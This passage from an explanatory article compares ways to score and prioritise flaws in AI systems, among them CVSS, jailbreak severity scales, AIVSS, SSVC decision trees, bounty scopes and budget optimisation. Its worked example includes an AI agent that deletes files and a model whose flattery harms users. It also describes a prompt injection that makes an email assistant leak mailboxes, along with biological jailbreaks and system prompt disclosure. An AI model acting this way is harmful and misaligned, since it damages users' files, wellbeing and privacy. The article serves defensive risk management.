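System prompt disclosure falls from third place to fifth, because a quick repair no longer makes up for a severity of 2. But the mailbox leak now ties with image mislabelling, which is both less severe and less exploitable. The leak's 60-day repair determines its score, so lowering its severity from 8 to 5 would not change the score. The usual remedy, adding a small fraction of the total shortfall to each flaw's score, would break the tie in favour of the leak, whose shortfalls total 9 against 13.5 for image mislabelling.

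A Chebyshev score suits decisions in which one bad value should count heavily against an option, as when a buyer rejects a comfortable car because it has no brakes. But a dangerous flaw should not rank much lower just because it takes a long time to fix. If the team leaves fix cost out of the score, the mailbox leak comes first with a largest shortfall of 2, ahead of harmful flattery with 4. The team can then consider fix cost separately.

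### CVSS: from an equation to an expert ranking

Users of CVSS do not have to choose weights, because FIRST, the US non-profit organisation that maintains the system, has built them in. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the arithmetic for version 3.1, which adds an impact score to an exploitability score. If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the equations are:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

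Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four inputs describe how the attacker reaches the system (*AV*), how complex the attack is (*AC*), what privileges it requires (*PR*) and whether a user has to do something (*UI*).

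Suppose the assistant in the six-flaw example reads every incoming email automatically. An attacker can reach it over the internet (0.85) with a simple attack (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without any action by the user (0.85). Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The attacker sees private mail (*C* = 0.56) but doesn't alter it or make it unavailable, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The unrounded values add up to about 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, a "High" score. If the assessor treats the mailbox as a separate component affected by the flaw, different equations apply and the score is 8.6.

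Impact can contribute at most 5.87 points and exploitability 3.89, so the built-in weights are roughly 60 to 40. FIRST did not derive constants such as 6.42 from a theory of harm. Its experts first assigned real vulnerabilities to severity groups, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it approximated their ratings. (NIST has since tested the version 3 equation against expert opinion.)

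The equation gives any flaw with no impact a score of 0, however easy it is to exploit. This avoids the mistake that a plain weighted sum makes with the harmless flaw. But harmful flattery and the biological jailbreak hurt people without compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any computer system, so an assessor who applies the definitions literally has to give both of them 0.

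Version 4.0, released in 2023, abandoned the equation. Its inputs allow about 15 million different vectors, far too many for anybody to rank one by one. FIRST (2023) describes in its user guide how the developers proceeded instead:

1. They grouped the vectors into 270 sets of roughly equal severity.
2. Experts compared vectors that represented the different sets.
3. From these comparisons, the developers calculated an order of the sets, from least to most severe.
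4. Experts decided where in this order "Medium", "High" and "Critical" should begin, so that the bands would match those of version 3.
5. The developers spread the sets in each band over the scores available there, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for "Critical", and added small adjustments for differences within a set.

The number 270 comes from six groups of inputs. One group, for example, combines the attacker's route, the required privileges and the user's involvement. Four groups have three levels and two have two, which makes 3⁴ × 2² = 324 combinations. Of these, 54 cannot occur because their levels contradict each other, which leaves 270. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the six levels together form a "MacroVector", a code that the user looks up in a table to find the score.

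With the same assumptions as before, the mailbox leak scores 8.7 in version 4.0, which is 1.2 points above its version 3.1 score but still in the "High" band. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, a base score reflects worst-case assumptions about threats and the user's environment until somebody supplies better information.

Version 4.0 shows that an order can be written as a score. Experts ranked the sets first, and the numbers were assigned afterwards, without a weight for severity or exploitability. A lookup table can therefore express judgements that no weighted sum could reproduce, but the reasons behind it are harder to inspect. A user can see that one set ranks above another, but the only explanation is the experts' comparisons.

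Neither version includes the cost of a repair, and base scores are not meant to rank repairs. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base score as a starting point from the vendor, based on a reasonable worst case without protective measures. Users should then add what they know about current attacks and their own business.

### Scores for jailbreaks

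A score of 0 for a biological jailbreak doesn't help an AI developer, and several organisations have designed scores specifically for jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for generative AI, uses a weighted sum of four inputs: the share of AI vendors affected (weight 0.25), the share of models affected (0.15), the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works (0.3) and the fidelity of the answers (0.3). In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. Anyone can see and dispute the weights, but all four inputs measure how widely and how well a technique works, so the total does not reflect how much damage the answers could do.

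Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale adds four ratings: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could find it. The sum determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, scoring stops at level 0. Like the zero rule in CVSS 3.1, this overrides the sum in the case where adding the ratings would be most obviously wrong.

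Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be at level 0 because every scanner already detects the vulnerability. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a flaw's score depends on the other tools available and goes out of date as they improve.

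Assessors may raise the calculated level, but not lower it, when they think the formula underestimates the danger. One permitted reason is that the developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon. In the weighted sums above, by contrast, a long repair moves a flaw down the list. Both approaches make sense, because a flaw that stays open for months exposes users for longer, while fixing it gives less protection for each day of work. A long repair should therefore raise a flaw's severity score but lower its priority for repair. A team that uses the severity score to order repairs will move slow repairs up the list when they should move down.

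The industry may yet settle on a common scale. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style system in November 2026. The system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

### AIVSS: a score for AI agents

Unlike jailbreak scores, which deal with misuse of a model, AIVSS deals with agents, which can act on their own and use other software. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web security risks, develops it. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8, which appears to be the latest, to 19 March 2026. AIVSS is based on the premise that the same technical weakness is more dangerous in an agent that can act on it than in a passive program.

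The formula takes a CVSS 4.0 score, *B*, and closes part of the gap between it and 10:

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*] × *M*.

*F* is the sum of ten amplification factors, each of which is 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 without effective protective measures, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

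For the mailbox leak, the factors might look like this:

| Factor | Assumption about the email assistant | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Autonomy | Sends messages without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Can read and write, but only email | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Ordinary text directly triggers actions | 1 |
| Context | Uses a narrow range of signals | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in its responses, with weak safeguards | 1 |
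| Opacity | Keeps partial logs | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Remembers only the current session | 0.5 |
| Identity | Always uses the same account | 0 |
| Other agents | Works alone | 0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change its own instructions or tools | 0 |

The factors add up to 5. With a CVSS score of 8.7, a working demonstration and no protection, the result is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 9.33. AIVSS rounds this to 9.3, so the leak moves from "High" to "Critical". Partial protection would reduce the score to 7.7 and strong protection to 6.3. OWASP describes the value for strong protection as provisional because its designers agreed on it without data from real deployments.

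The breakdown is the most useful part of the method because developers can't tell from the total alone what to fix. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the agent's properties add 5.0 points, for a total of 7.1. OWASP concludes that the developer should restrict the agent's autonomy, memory or tools, because patching the technical weakness alone would hardly reduce the risk.

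AIVSS adds less as a way of ranking flaws. In OWASP's ten examples, only one of the 45 pairs changes order from the CVSS ranking, although OWASP warns that amplification can significantly reshuffle it. Cascading failures score lower than identity impersonation under CVSS (7.1 against 7.4) but higher under AIVSS (9.4 against 9.3). OWASP also advises users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, which makes these two flaws tie. AIVSS puts seven of the ten examples in the "Critical" band, compared with three under CVSS, so a team that follows the advice has more ties than before.

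The formula causes this compression. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 gets an AIVSS score of 7.3 if the agent's factors add up to 7.5, a working demonstration exists and there is no protection. Flaws with the same factors, threat level and protection always keep their CVSS order. OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores, because they are ordinal. CVSS scores are ordinal too, yet the formula subtracts them from 10 and multiplies the result.

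OWASP is working with industry and academic partners on a companion method that uses decision trees from SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) to turn the severity bands into repair decisions.

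## Sorting flaws into action categories

AIVSS rates the mailbox leak "Critical", but someone still has to decide whether engineers should fix it immediately or in the next release. SSVC, which OWASP wants to combine with AIVSS, uses decision trees that give a timeframe for action instead of a score.

CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* suggests four such instructions for software makers and their customers: defer the fix, make it in regularly scheduled time, make it sooner with extra resources, or make it immediately with all available resources, even if that means pausing normal operations.

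### What to do and by when

Categories match the decisions managers make. Managers assign people and set dates, and the difference between scores of 7.2 and 7.3 doesn't help them do either. CERT/CC also wants every question and outcome to make sense to non-experts, and it expects different organisations to reach different answers about the same flaw. For example, the maker of a faulty software library should hurry, while a company whose product includes the library but never runs the faulty part can probably wait.

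A more ambitious argument is that some harms should not be traded against fix cost. In a weighted sum, a large enough saving in labour can outweigh any harm. With the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, a flaw with a severity of 10 would rank below an equally exploitable flaw with a severity of 2 if it took over 480 engineer-days longer to repair (60 for each point of severity). Raising the weight on severity would only move the point at which this happens. A company that finds the trade unacceptable could rule it out with a category, for example by deciding that any flaw that might cause mass death gets an immediate response, however much work the repair takes.

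### The US government's decision tree

CISA (2022), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published a version of SSVC for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. An analyst answers four questions about each vulnerability:

1. **Exploitation.** Are attackers using it? The answer is "active" if there is credible public evidence of attacks, "public proof of concept" if a demonstration is public or the method is well known, and otherwise "none".
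2. **Automatable.** Could an attacker reliably automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them?
3. **Technical impact.** Would the attacker gain total control of the software, or see all the information on the system? If not, the impact is "partial".
4. **Mission and well-being.** How much essential work depends on the software, and how badly could people suffer? The answer is "low", "medium" or "high". Several likely deaths are enough for "high", and widespread psychological harm that requires therapy is enough for "medium".

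The answers can combine in 36 ways, and each combination leads to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the organisation should do | Combinations |
|---|---|---:|
| Track | Fix within the standard update timeline and reassess if new information appears | 18 |
| Track* | Fix within the same timeline, but watch more closely for changes | 4 |
| Attend | Involve supervisors and fix sooner than the standard timeline | 10 |
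| Act | Involve supervisors and leadership and fix as soon as possible | 4 |

Analysts cannot answer "unknown" and must choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA admits that this requires reliable historical evidence. Analysts also record how difficult the repair is, including whether it would make the system less useful than is normally acceptable, but the difficulty never changes the outcome.

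### Three AI flaws in the tree

Putting flaws from the six-flaw example through this tree requires some assumptions. Attackers know how to hide instructions in an email, can send thousands of such emails automatically and can obtain everything in a mailbox. The email assistant supports essential work at several public bodies. Only the company's staff know the biological jailbreak, which takes human skill to use and could lead to many deaths. Harmful flattery causes widespread psychological harm.

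| Question | Mailbox leak | Biological jailbreak | Harmful flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Public proof of concept | None | None (no attacker) |
| Automatable | Yes | No | No (no attacker) |
| Technical impact | Total | Partial | Partial |
| Mission and well-being | Medium | High | Medium |
| **Outcome** | **Track\*** | **Track** | **Track** |

All three flaws can wait for the normal update cycle. The mailbox leak may soon need a faster fix, because credible evidence of a single attack would move it from Track* to Act.

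The result for the biological jailbreak is harder to defend, because the most severe flaw on the list lands in the lowest category. All four combinations that lead to Act require active exploitation, and for a biological weapon the first evidence of exploitation could be the attack itself. The result also depends on whether the exploit can be automated, a question that barely fits a jailbreak. CISA usually treats a required login as a barrier to automation, which suggests "no" for a jailbreak that works only from a user account. But an analyst might answer "yes" because one person could paste the same request into a thousand accounts, and the flaw would then rise to Attend.

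The first two questions have no sensible answer for harmful flattery. The guide defines active exploitation as use by "cyber threat actors", so the literal answer to the first is "none", although the flaw appears in everyday conversations. Nobody needs to automate it either. The fourth question fits, because CISA counts psychological harm, which CVSS does not cover. But even if the flattery were likely to cause several deaths, which would raise the answer to "high", the outcome would still be Track.

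The result would be different if the company asked whether the flaw already occurs and whether it can occur many times without special effort. Two answers of "yes", treated like "active" and "automatable", would move harmful flattery to Attend, or to Act if deaths were likely. CERT/CC encourages organisations to write their own questions but discourages them from redefining existing ones, so that "exploitation" means the same thing everywhere. An AI developer would therefore do best to build its own tree, with questions about ordinary use and a rule that a risk of mass death is always rated Attend or higher.

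CISA has since adopted a simpler tree that sets deadlines. In a directive of 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and allowed them to postpone low-risk ones. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, agencies have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines, so they must start by 7 December 2026. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the tree's four questions: whether the vulnerability is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they would gain total control. Depending on the answers, the agency has three days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next major upgrade to fix the vulnerability. In some of the three-day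 cases, it must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

Under these rules, the mailbox leak would get three days, and the biological jailbreak and harmful flattery would get 60 days each. None of the questions concerns harm to people. The deadlines are also meant for agencies that install finished patches. A developer that still has to write the repair would need 20 engineers, working without slowing each other down, to do 60 engineer-days of work in three days. In practice, the developer would meet the deadline with a workaround, such as requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything, and finish the repair later.

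### How Microsoft and OpenAI sort reports

AI companies don't generally publish the order in which they fix flaws, but some publish rules for sorting the reports they receive. Microsoft sorts security vulnerabilities in its AI systems into severity classes. A prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data is "Critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "Important" if the victim has to click on something. The mailbox leak would be Critical, because the assistant reads incoming email automatically.

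Microsoft decides only whether problems with a model's content are in scope for investigation, and assigns them no severity class. Its list of concerns includes profanity and dangerous biological information that is not readily available to the public, but does not rank one above the other. Harmful flattery also fits the classification badly. Misleading content counts under "information integrity" only if there was an intent to deceive, a test poorly suited to a model that flatters everyone. Some flattering answers would qualify under other headings, for example if they encouraged self-harm. An agent that deletes files without any attacker involved has no obvious heading, although Microsoft reserves the right to classify unlisted problems as it sees fit.

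Microsoft no longer treats system prompt disclosure as a vulnerability. Its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* describes the original 2023 classification, which included it. The current rule gives a more sensible result than equal weights, which put the disclosure almost level with the mailbox leak.

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws that can cause harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the maximum reward is $7,500 for a severe and consistently reproducible flaw with clear recommended countermeasures.

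A prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This threshold helps OpenAI's engineers, who would struggle to test a repair for a failure they rarely see, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works 40% of the time doesn't qualify, yet if attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it in five emails has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92).

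Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Fix cost therefore affects whether a flaw qualifies, although it cannot change the outcome of CISA's tree. A flaw that can be fixed by adding a confirmation button to an agent is more likely to qualify than one that requires retraining a model.

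OpenAI handles biological jailbreaks in a separate private programme, which requires researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. In July 2026, it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). For the 2025 round, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) defined a universal jailbreak as a single prompt that made the model answer all ten of the company's test questions. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could earn $10,000.

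### What bounty prices reveal

OpenAI pays considerably more for the worst security vulnerabilities than for safety flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives maximum payouts, before bonuses, of $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT and $100,000 for an exceptional one. Treating these payouts as a severity scale would imply that OpenAI considers an exceptional software bug twice as bad as a universal biological jailbreak and 13 times as bad as the worst flaw covered by its safety programme.

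That conclusion would be wrong, or at least unsupported, because a bounty is a price for information. Its size depends on how long an outsider needs to find the flaw, whether the company's own staff would find it anyway, and how much criminals would offer for it. Users complain about harmful flattery for free, so a company has little reason to pay for a report of it, however much damage it does. The biology reward may have doubled because OpenAI became more worried about biological attacks, or because better safeguards made universal jailbreaks harder to find.

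Prices show which reports a company is willing to pay for and roughly how much it wants them. A company can still want reports that one of its programmes excludes. OpenAI's public safety programme pays nothing for jailbreaks, but its private one pays almost seven times the public maximum for a certain kind of jailbreak.

Other companies' bounties follow no common pattern. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same for these as for traditional vulnerabilities, nine usually paid more and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe traditional vulnerability.

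### What AI vendors accept and exclude

The prices come from a wider study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, with data up to August 2025. Piao and colleagues found no public way to report a vulnerability at 36% of the vendors. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table shows how often these policies placed some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
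|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing of permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors nearly always accept reports of flaws that break a traditional security rule, such as one customer seeing another's data. They are much less willing to accept reports of flaws in what the model writes. Eight vendors justified exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, seven cited expected model behavior, five cited poor reproducibility, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google gave a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks, saying that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible".

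The exclusions cover much of the harm that reaches the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the 320 incidents that the researchers linked to these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The comparison is rough because the incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which depends heavily on news coverage, and because a vendor may accept reports of problems that its policy doesn't mention. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, has patched a prompt injection although its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

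### Deadlines set by law

A company's own scope rules cannot exempt it from legal reporting deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours. Staff have to investigate and report any qualifying incident, regardless of where the company ranked the underlying flaw.

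These deadlines cover reports, so they don't determine when the company must finish a repair. They also apply only if an incident meets the legal definition. A dangerous flaw that has not yet caused such an incident, like the biological jailbreak in the example, can stay at the bottom of an internal list without breaching either deadline.

### Coarse scores, ties and exclusions

A sceptic could say that categories are just coarse scores. Anyone can number the four outcomes from 1 to 4, and whoever drew the tree had to decide how much automation matters compared with technical impact, just as someone choosing weights must. Categories also create sudden jumps. For example, one confirmed attack moves the mailbox leak from Track* to Act.

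CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* reproduces the severity ratings of CVSS 4.0 in decision tables that contain no numerical scores. CERT/CC concludes that nobody needs the scores to set priorities, but the result also shows how similar scoring and decision tables can be.

CISA's tree can still express priorities that a weighted sum with cut-offs cannot. When a proof of concept is public and the effect on mission and well-being is medium, a vulnerability that gives total control but cannot be automated gets Track*, while one that can be automated but gives only partial control gets Track, so total control counts for more than automation. When attacks are active and the effect is low, the first combination gets Track and the second gets Attend, so automation counts for more. No fixed weights can produce both results. The reversal is reasonable because how fast attacks can spread matters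 more once they are under way, but choosing such a tree is still a value judgement.

Ties are a more practical problem. CISA's tree puts the biological jailbreak and harmful flattery in the same category, with no indication of which to repair first. The order hardly matters if the team can repair everything in a category before the deadline. If it can't, fix cost can serve as a tie-breaker. Suppose the mailbox leak, harmful flattery and file deletion are all due in 60 working days and the company has one engineer. If the engineer takes the quickest repair first, she finishes file deletion on day 20 and harmful flattery on day 60. If she starts with the leak, she finishes only the leak by the deadline. But the leak is the most severe of the three, so repairing it might prevent more harm than repairing the other two, and the categories alone can't show which order is better.

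Scope rules can do more damage, because they can remove a serious flaw before anybody ranks it. Their defenders can answer that a bounty's scope determines whom the company pays, not what it repairs. A company that paid for every rude answer would also overwhelm its staff with trivial reports. OpenAI's private biology programme shows that a flaw can be out of scope in one programme and a priority in another. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors that reject AI reports in their main programme but accept them, without payment, through another channel.

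This defence works only if somebody ranks the reports from the other channel against the rest. Piao and colleagues don't know which departments receive them. They recommend that vendors at least track content problems, though they don't argue that vendors should accept them as vulnerabilities. A developer could go further and keep excluded reports on the same list as accepted ones, with a severity rating for each, so that it doesn't leave a flaw unfixed just because it decided not to pay for the report.

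## Choosing a set of fixes within a budget

If a company with 60 engineer-days can put a number on the harm that each repair prevents, it can use the totals to choose between fixing the mailbox leak and fixing both file deletion and harmful flattery. If it uses severity times exploitability, fixing file deletion and flattery is worth 35 + 60 = 95 points, and fixing the leak is worth 72. The leak should therefore wait, even though fixing it is worth more than either of the other repairs alone.

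The strongest argument against ranking flaws at all is that a manager has to decide which repairs to make in the time available, and rarely needs to know whether one flaw is more urgent than another. Fixing a flaw near the top of every list may take days in which the team could have fixed three others. A team that compares whole sets of repairs can treat fix cost as a limit, so it doesn't have to decide how many engineer-days a point of severity is worth.

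Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable load that a bag can hold:

maximise Σ *v*ⱼ*z*ⱼ, subject to Σ *c*ⱼ*z*ⱼ ≤ *B*.

Here *v*ⱼ is the value of repairing flaw *j*, *c*ⱼ is its fix cost and *B* is the budget. *z*ⱼ is 1 if the team makes the repair and 0 if it doesn't. *Reducing Attack Surface by Learning Adversarial* (2022) arrives at the same problem for a network defender choosing patches, and uses scores such as CVSS to estimate an attacker's gain. Software can solve the problem as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. With six flaws, a person can check all 64 sets by hand.

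### From 100 engineer-days to 102

| Flaw | Value | Engineer-days | Value per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System prompt disclosure | 18 | 2 | 9.00 |
| File deletion | 35 | 20 | 1.75 |
| Harmful flattery | 60 | 40 | 1.50 |
| Mailbox leak | 72 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Image mislabelling | 20 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Biological jailbreak | 30 | 90 | 0.33 |

With 100 engineer-days, the best set of fixes covers harmful flattery, file deletion, system prompt disclosure and image mislabelling. It removes 133 points in 87 days, and the 13 days left over are too few for either of the remaining repairs. With 102 days, the best set drops the fixes for file deletion and image mislabelling and adds the one for the mailbox leak. This set removes 150 points, 17 more than the first, and uses all 102 days.

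A team could instead rank the flaws by value per day and work down the list, skipping any repair that no longer fits. With a budget of 100 days, this method finds the best set, worth 133 points. With 102 days, it still reaches only 133 points, although a better set is available. Ranking by value alone finds the best set at 102 days, but at 100 days it selects the leak and flattery for 132 points, one short of the best.

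No single list gives the best set for every budget. With 82 days, the best choice is to fix the leak, file deletion and disclosure, for 125 points. A list produces this set only if the leak comes before both flattery and mislabelling, because fixing either of those first would leave too few days for the leak. With 87 days, the best set doesn't include the leak, but the same list still selects it, because file deletion and disclosure are the only repairs within the budget that can come before it, and they leave 65 days, enough for the leak.

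Choosing repairs in order of value per day loses at most the value of the first repair that doesn't fit the budget, compared with the best possible set. This loss is small when each repair takes only a small part of the budget. For a company that installs thousands of patches, each in a few minutes, a sorted list is almost as good as an integer programme. An AI developer whose repairs take 40, 60 or 90 days has more to gain from comparing sets. Pareto ranking, by contrast, works best on long lists.

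### The missing jailbreak

Neither plan includes the biological jailbreak, the most severe flaw in the table. Its low exploitability is only part of the reason. If every user could trigger it, its exploitability would be 10 and its value 100. With 100 days, the company could then fix only the jailbreak and system prompt disclosure, for a total of 118 points, which is less than the chosen plan's 133. At its actual exploitability of 3, the jailbreak would need a severity above 38 to enter the 100-day plan, but the maximum is 10.

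The problem is therefore the severity scale, on which the worst possible flaw scores less than twice as high as harmful flattery, which has a 6. An exact optimiser doesn't correct for this, so Jacobs and colleagues' warning against multiplying rough grades applies to budget methods too.

Even real frequencies can mislead. Cox (2009), *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk*, questions the common formula "risk is frequency times consequence". Suppose a company will retire a product in a year. One flaw is certain to cause an incident after 18 months. Another has a 50% chance of causing an equally bad incident tomorrow, and if it doesn't, it will cause one ten years from now. The first flaw has a shorter average wait, and so a higher frequency, but only the second can cause an incident before the product is retired.

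A company that will not accept a risk of mass death to save labour can add a constraint that requires every plan to fix the jailbreak. With 100 days, the best remaining plan fixes the jailbreak and system prompt disclosure, for 48 points. The company therefore gives up 85 points of other repairs, and managers can discuss that figure before they adopt the rule.

### VULCON

Farris, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *VULCON*, built a budget method for security teams that have to work through monthly scans of their networks. It proceeds roughly as follows:

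1. The team supplies its scan reports, details of each vulnerability, the importance of the affected machines and the hours its staff can work.
2. VULCON gives each vulnerability a utility, which measures how much the team gains by fixing it. According to Grisci and colleagues, this is a weighted sum of its CVSS severity, the number of months it has gone unfixed and its age. The user chooses the weights.
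3. From these utilities it calculates total vulnerability exposure, a measure of the unfixed vulnerabilities that remain in the network. A second measure, time-to-vulnerability remediation, is the delay between detecting a vulnerability and selecting it for repair.
4. An integer programme selects the vulnerabilities to fix, aiming to keep both exposure and delay low without exceeding the available hours.
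5. Whatever the team doesn't fix returns in the next round, with a higher utility because it has waited longer.

The last step prevents newer vulnerabilities from outranking an older one indefinitely. But because the utility is a sum, a trivial vulnerability that has waited long enough can outrank a dangerous new one. Exploitability has no separate term and enters only through the CVSS score.

Farris and colleagues tested VULCON on several months of real scans from a security operations centre, the department that monitors an organisation's networks. With a realistic number of staff, it reduced total exposure by 8.97%. Exposure is VULCON's own measure and depends on the user's weights, so this modest gain doesn't mean that attacks would fall by 9%. Perhaps more usefully, VULCON can also calculate how many staff a team needs each month to hold exposure at a chosen level.

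### Many quick fixes or one important one

Four of VULCON's five authors later tested two other ways of selecting vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Selection for Remediation* (Shah, Farris and colleagues, 2022) optimises the selection for one attribute at a time and then for several together. It again uses real scans and compares the results with both VULCON's choices and what the operations centre had done.

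The attribute being maximised can change the plan even when the budget stays the same. With 102 days for the six flaws, a team that maximises total severity fixes flattery, file deletion, disclosure and mislabelling, for 20 points. The set that includes the mailbox leak has only 16, because adding ratings gives a team more credit for closing more flaws.

*Deep VULMAN* (Hore, Shah and Bastian, 2022) argues that VULCON and similar models, which maximise total utility, will fill the schedule with minor vulnerabilities if these take far less time to fix than important ones. It proposes maximising the average importance of the selected vulnerabilities instead of the total.

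As published, that formula favors too few repairs. The average of a set cannot exceed its highest value, so one repair is always enough to reach the maximum. With 100 days for the six flaws, the formula would select only the mailbox leak, with an average of 72, and leave 40 days unused, because adding harmful flattery would lower the average to 66. Deep VULMAN selected many vulnerabilities in its tests, so the software presumably does more than the formula states. A team worried about minor repairs crowding out major ones would do better to keep maximizing the total value and give serious flaws much higher values.

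Hore and colleagues also tested Deep VULMAN against VULCON on a year of data from an operations centre. Deep VULMAN selected more vulnerabilities on high-value machines, on web and database servers and on machines with intrusion alerts. The comparison favoured Deep VULMAN because it uses all these features to calculate importance, and it was the first such system to use intrusion alerts.

Its treatment of time is more convincing. VULCON received the same number of hours each week, but Deep VULMAN used a program trained on simulated arrivals of vulnerabilities to decide how many hours to use now and how many to save. In one month, it used less than the weekly average in the first two weeks and saved the rest for a surge of new vulnerabilities in the last two. An AI developer might likewise save some of its 100 days for flaws nobody has found yet.

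### A Pareto front of sets

A Pareto front of sets, with risk removed and days spent as the two objectives, shows the manager that two days beyond 100 would add 17 points of risk removed, which a plan for exactly 100 days does not show. The front contains 18 of the 64 possible sets. The table lists the 11 that include system prompt disclosure. Each of the other seven, including the empty set, is a set from the table with system prompt disclosure taken out.

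| Engineer-days | Risk removed | Repairs |
|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 18 | Disclosure |
| 22 | 53 | Disclosure, file deletion |
| 42 | 78 | Disclosure, flattery |
| 62 | 113 | Disclosure, file deletion, flattery |
| 82 | 125 | Disclosure, file deletion, mailbox leak |
| 87 | 133 | Disclosure, file deletion, flattery, mislabelling |
| 102 | 150 | Disclosure, flattery, mailbox leak |
| 122 | 185 | Disclosure, file deletion, flattery, mailbox leak |
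| 147 | 205 | All except the biological jailbreak |
| 212 | 215 | All except mislabelling |
| 237 | 235 | All six |

Fix cost is a more sensible criterion for comparing sets of fixes than for comparing single flaws, where it put system prompt disclosure in the first tier. A Pareto front of sets shows how much risk the company can remove for a given number of days of work. A manager with 100 days can ignore the two-day plan, although it is on the front, and look for the set that removes the most risk within 100 days.

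Quick fixes for trivial flaws can still distort the result. With 100 days, the plan that removes 133 points beats fixing the leak and flattery by one point, and 18 of its points come from fixing system prompt disclosure. If the company decided, as Microsoft has, that disclosure is not a vulnerability, it would instead fix the leak, which exposes customers' email. A manager should therefore see the plans that fall just short of the front as well as those on it, especially when the values are rough.

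The front also contains plans that a weighted sum would never select. Suppose the company subtracts a fixed number of points from a plan's value for each engineer-day the plan uses, then picks the plan with the highest result. The 62-day plan beats the 102-day plan if the company subtracts 1.2 points or more per day, and the 122-day plan beats it if the company subtracts 1.2 or less. Yet the 102-day plan is the best one available to a company that has 102 engineer-days and cannot hire anyone.

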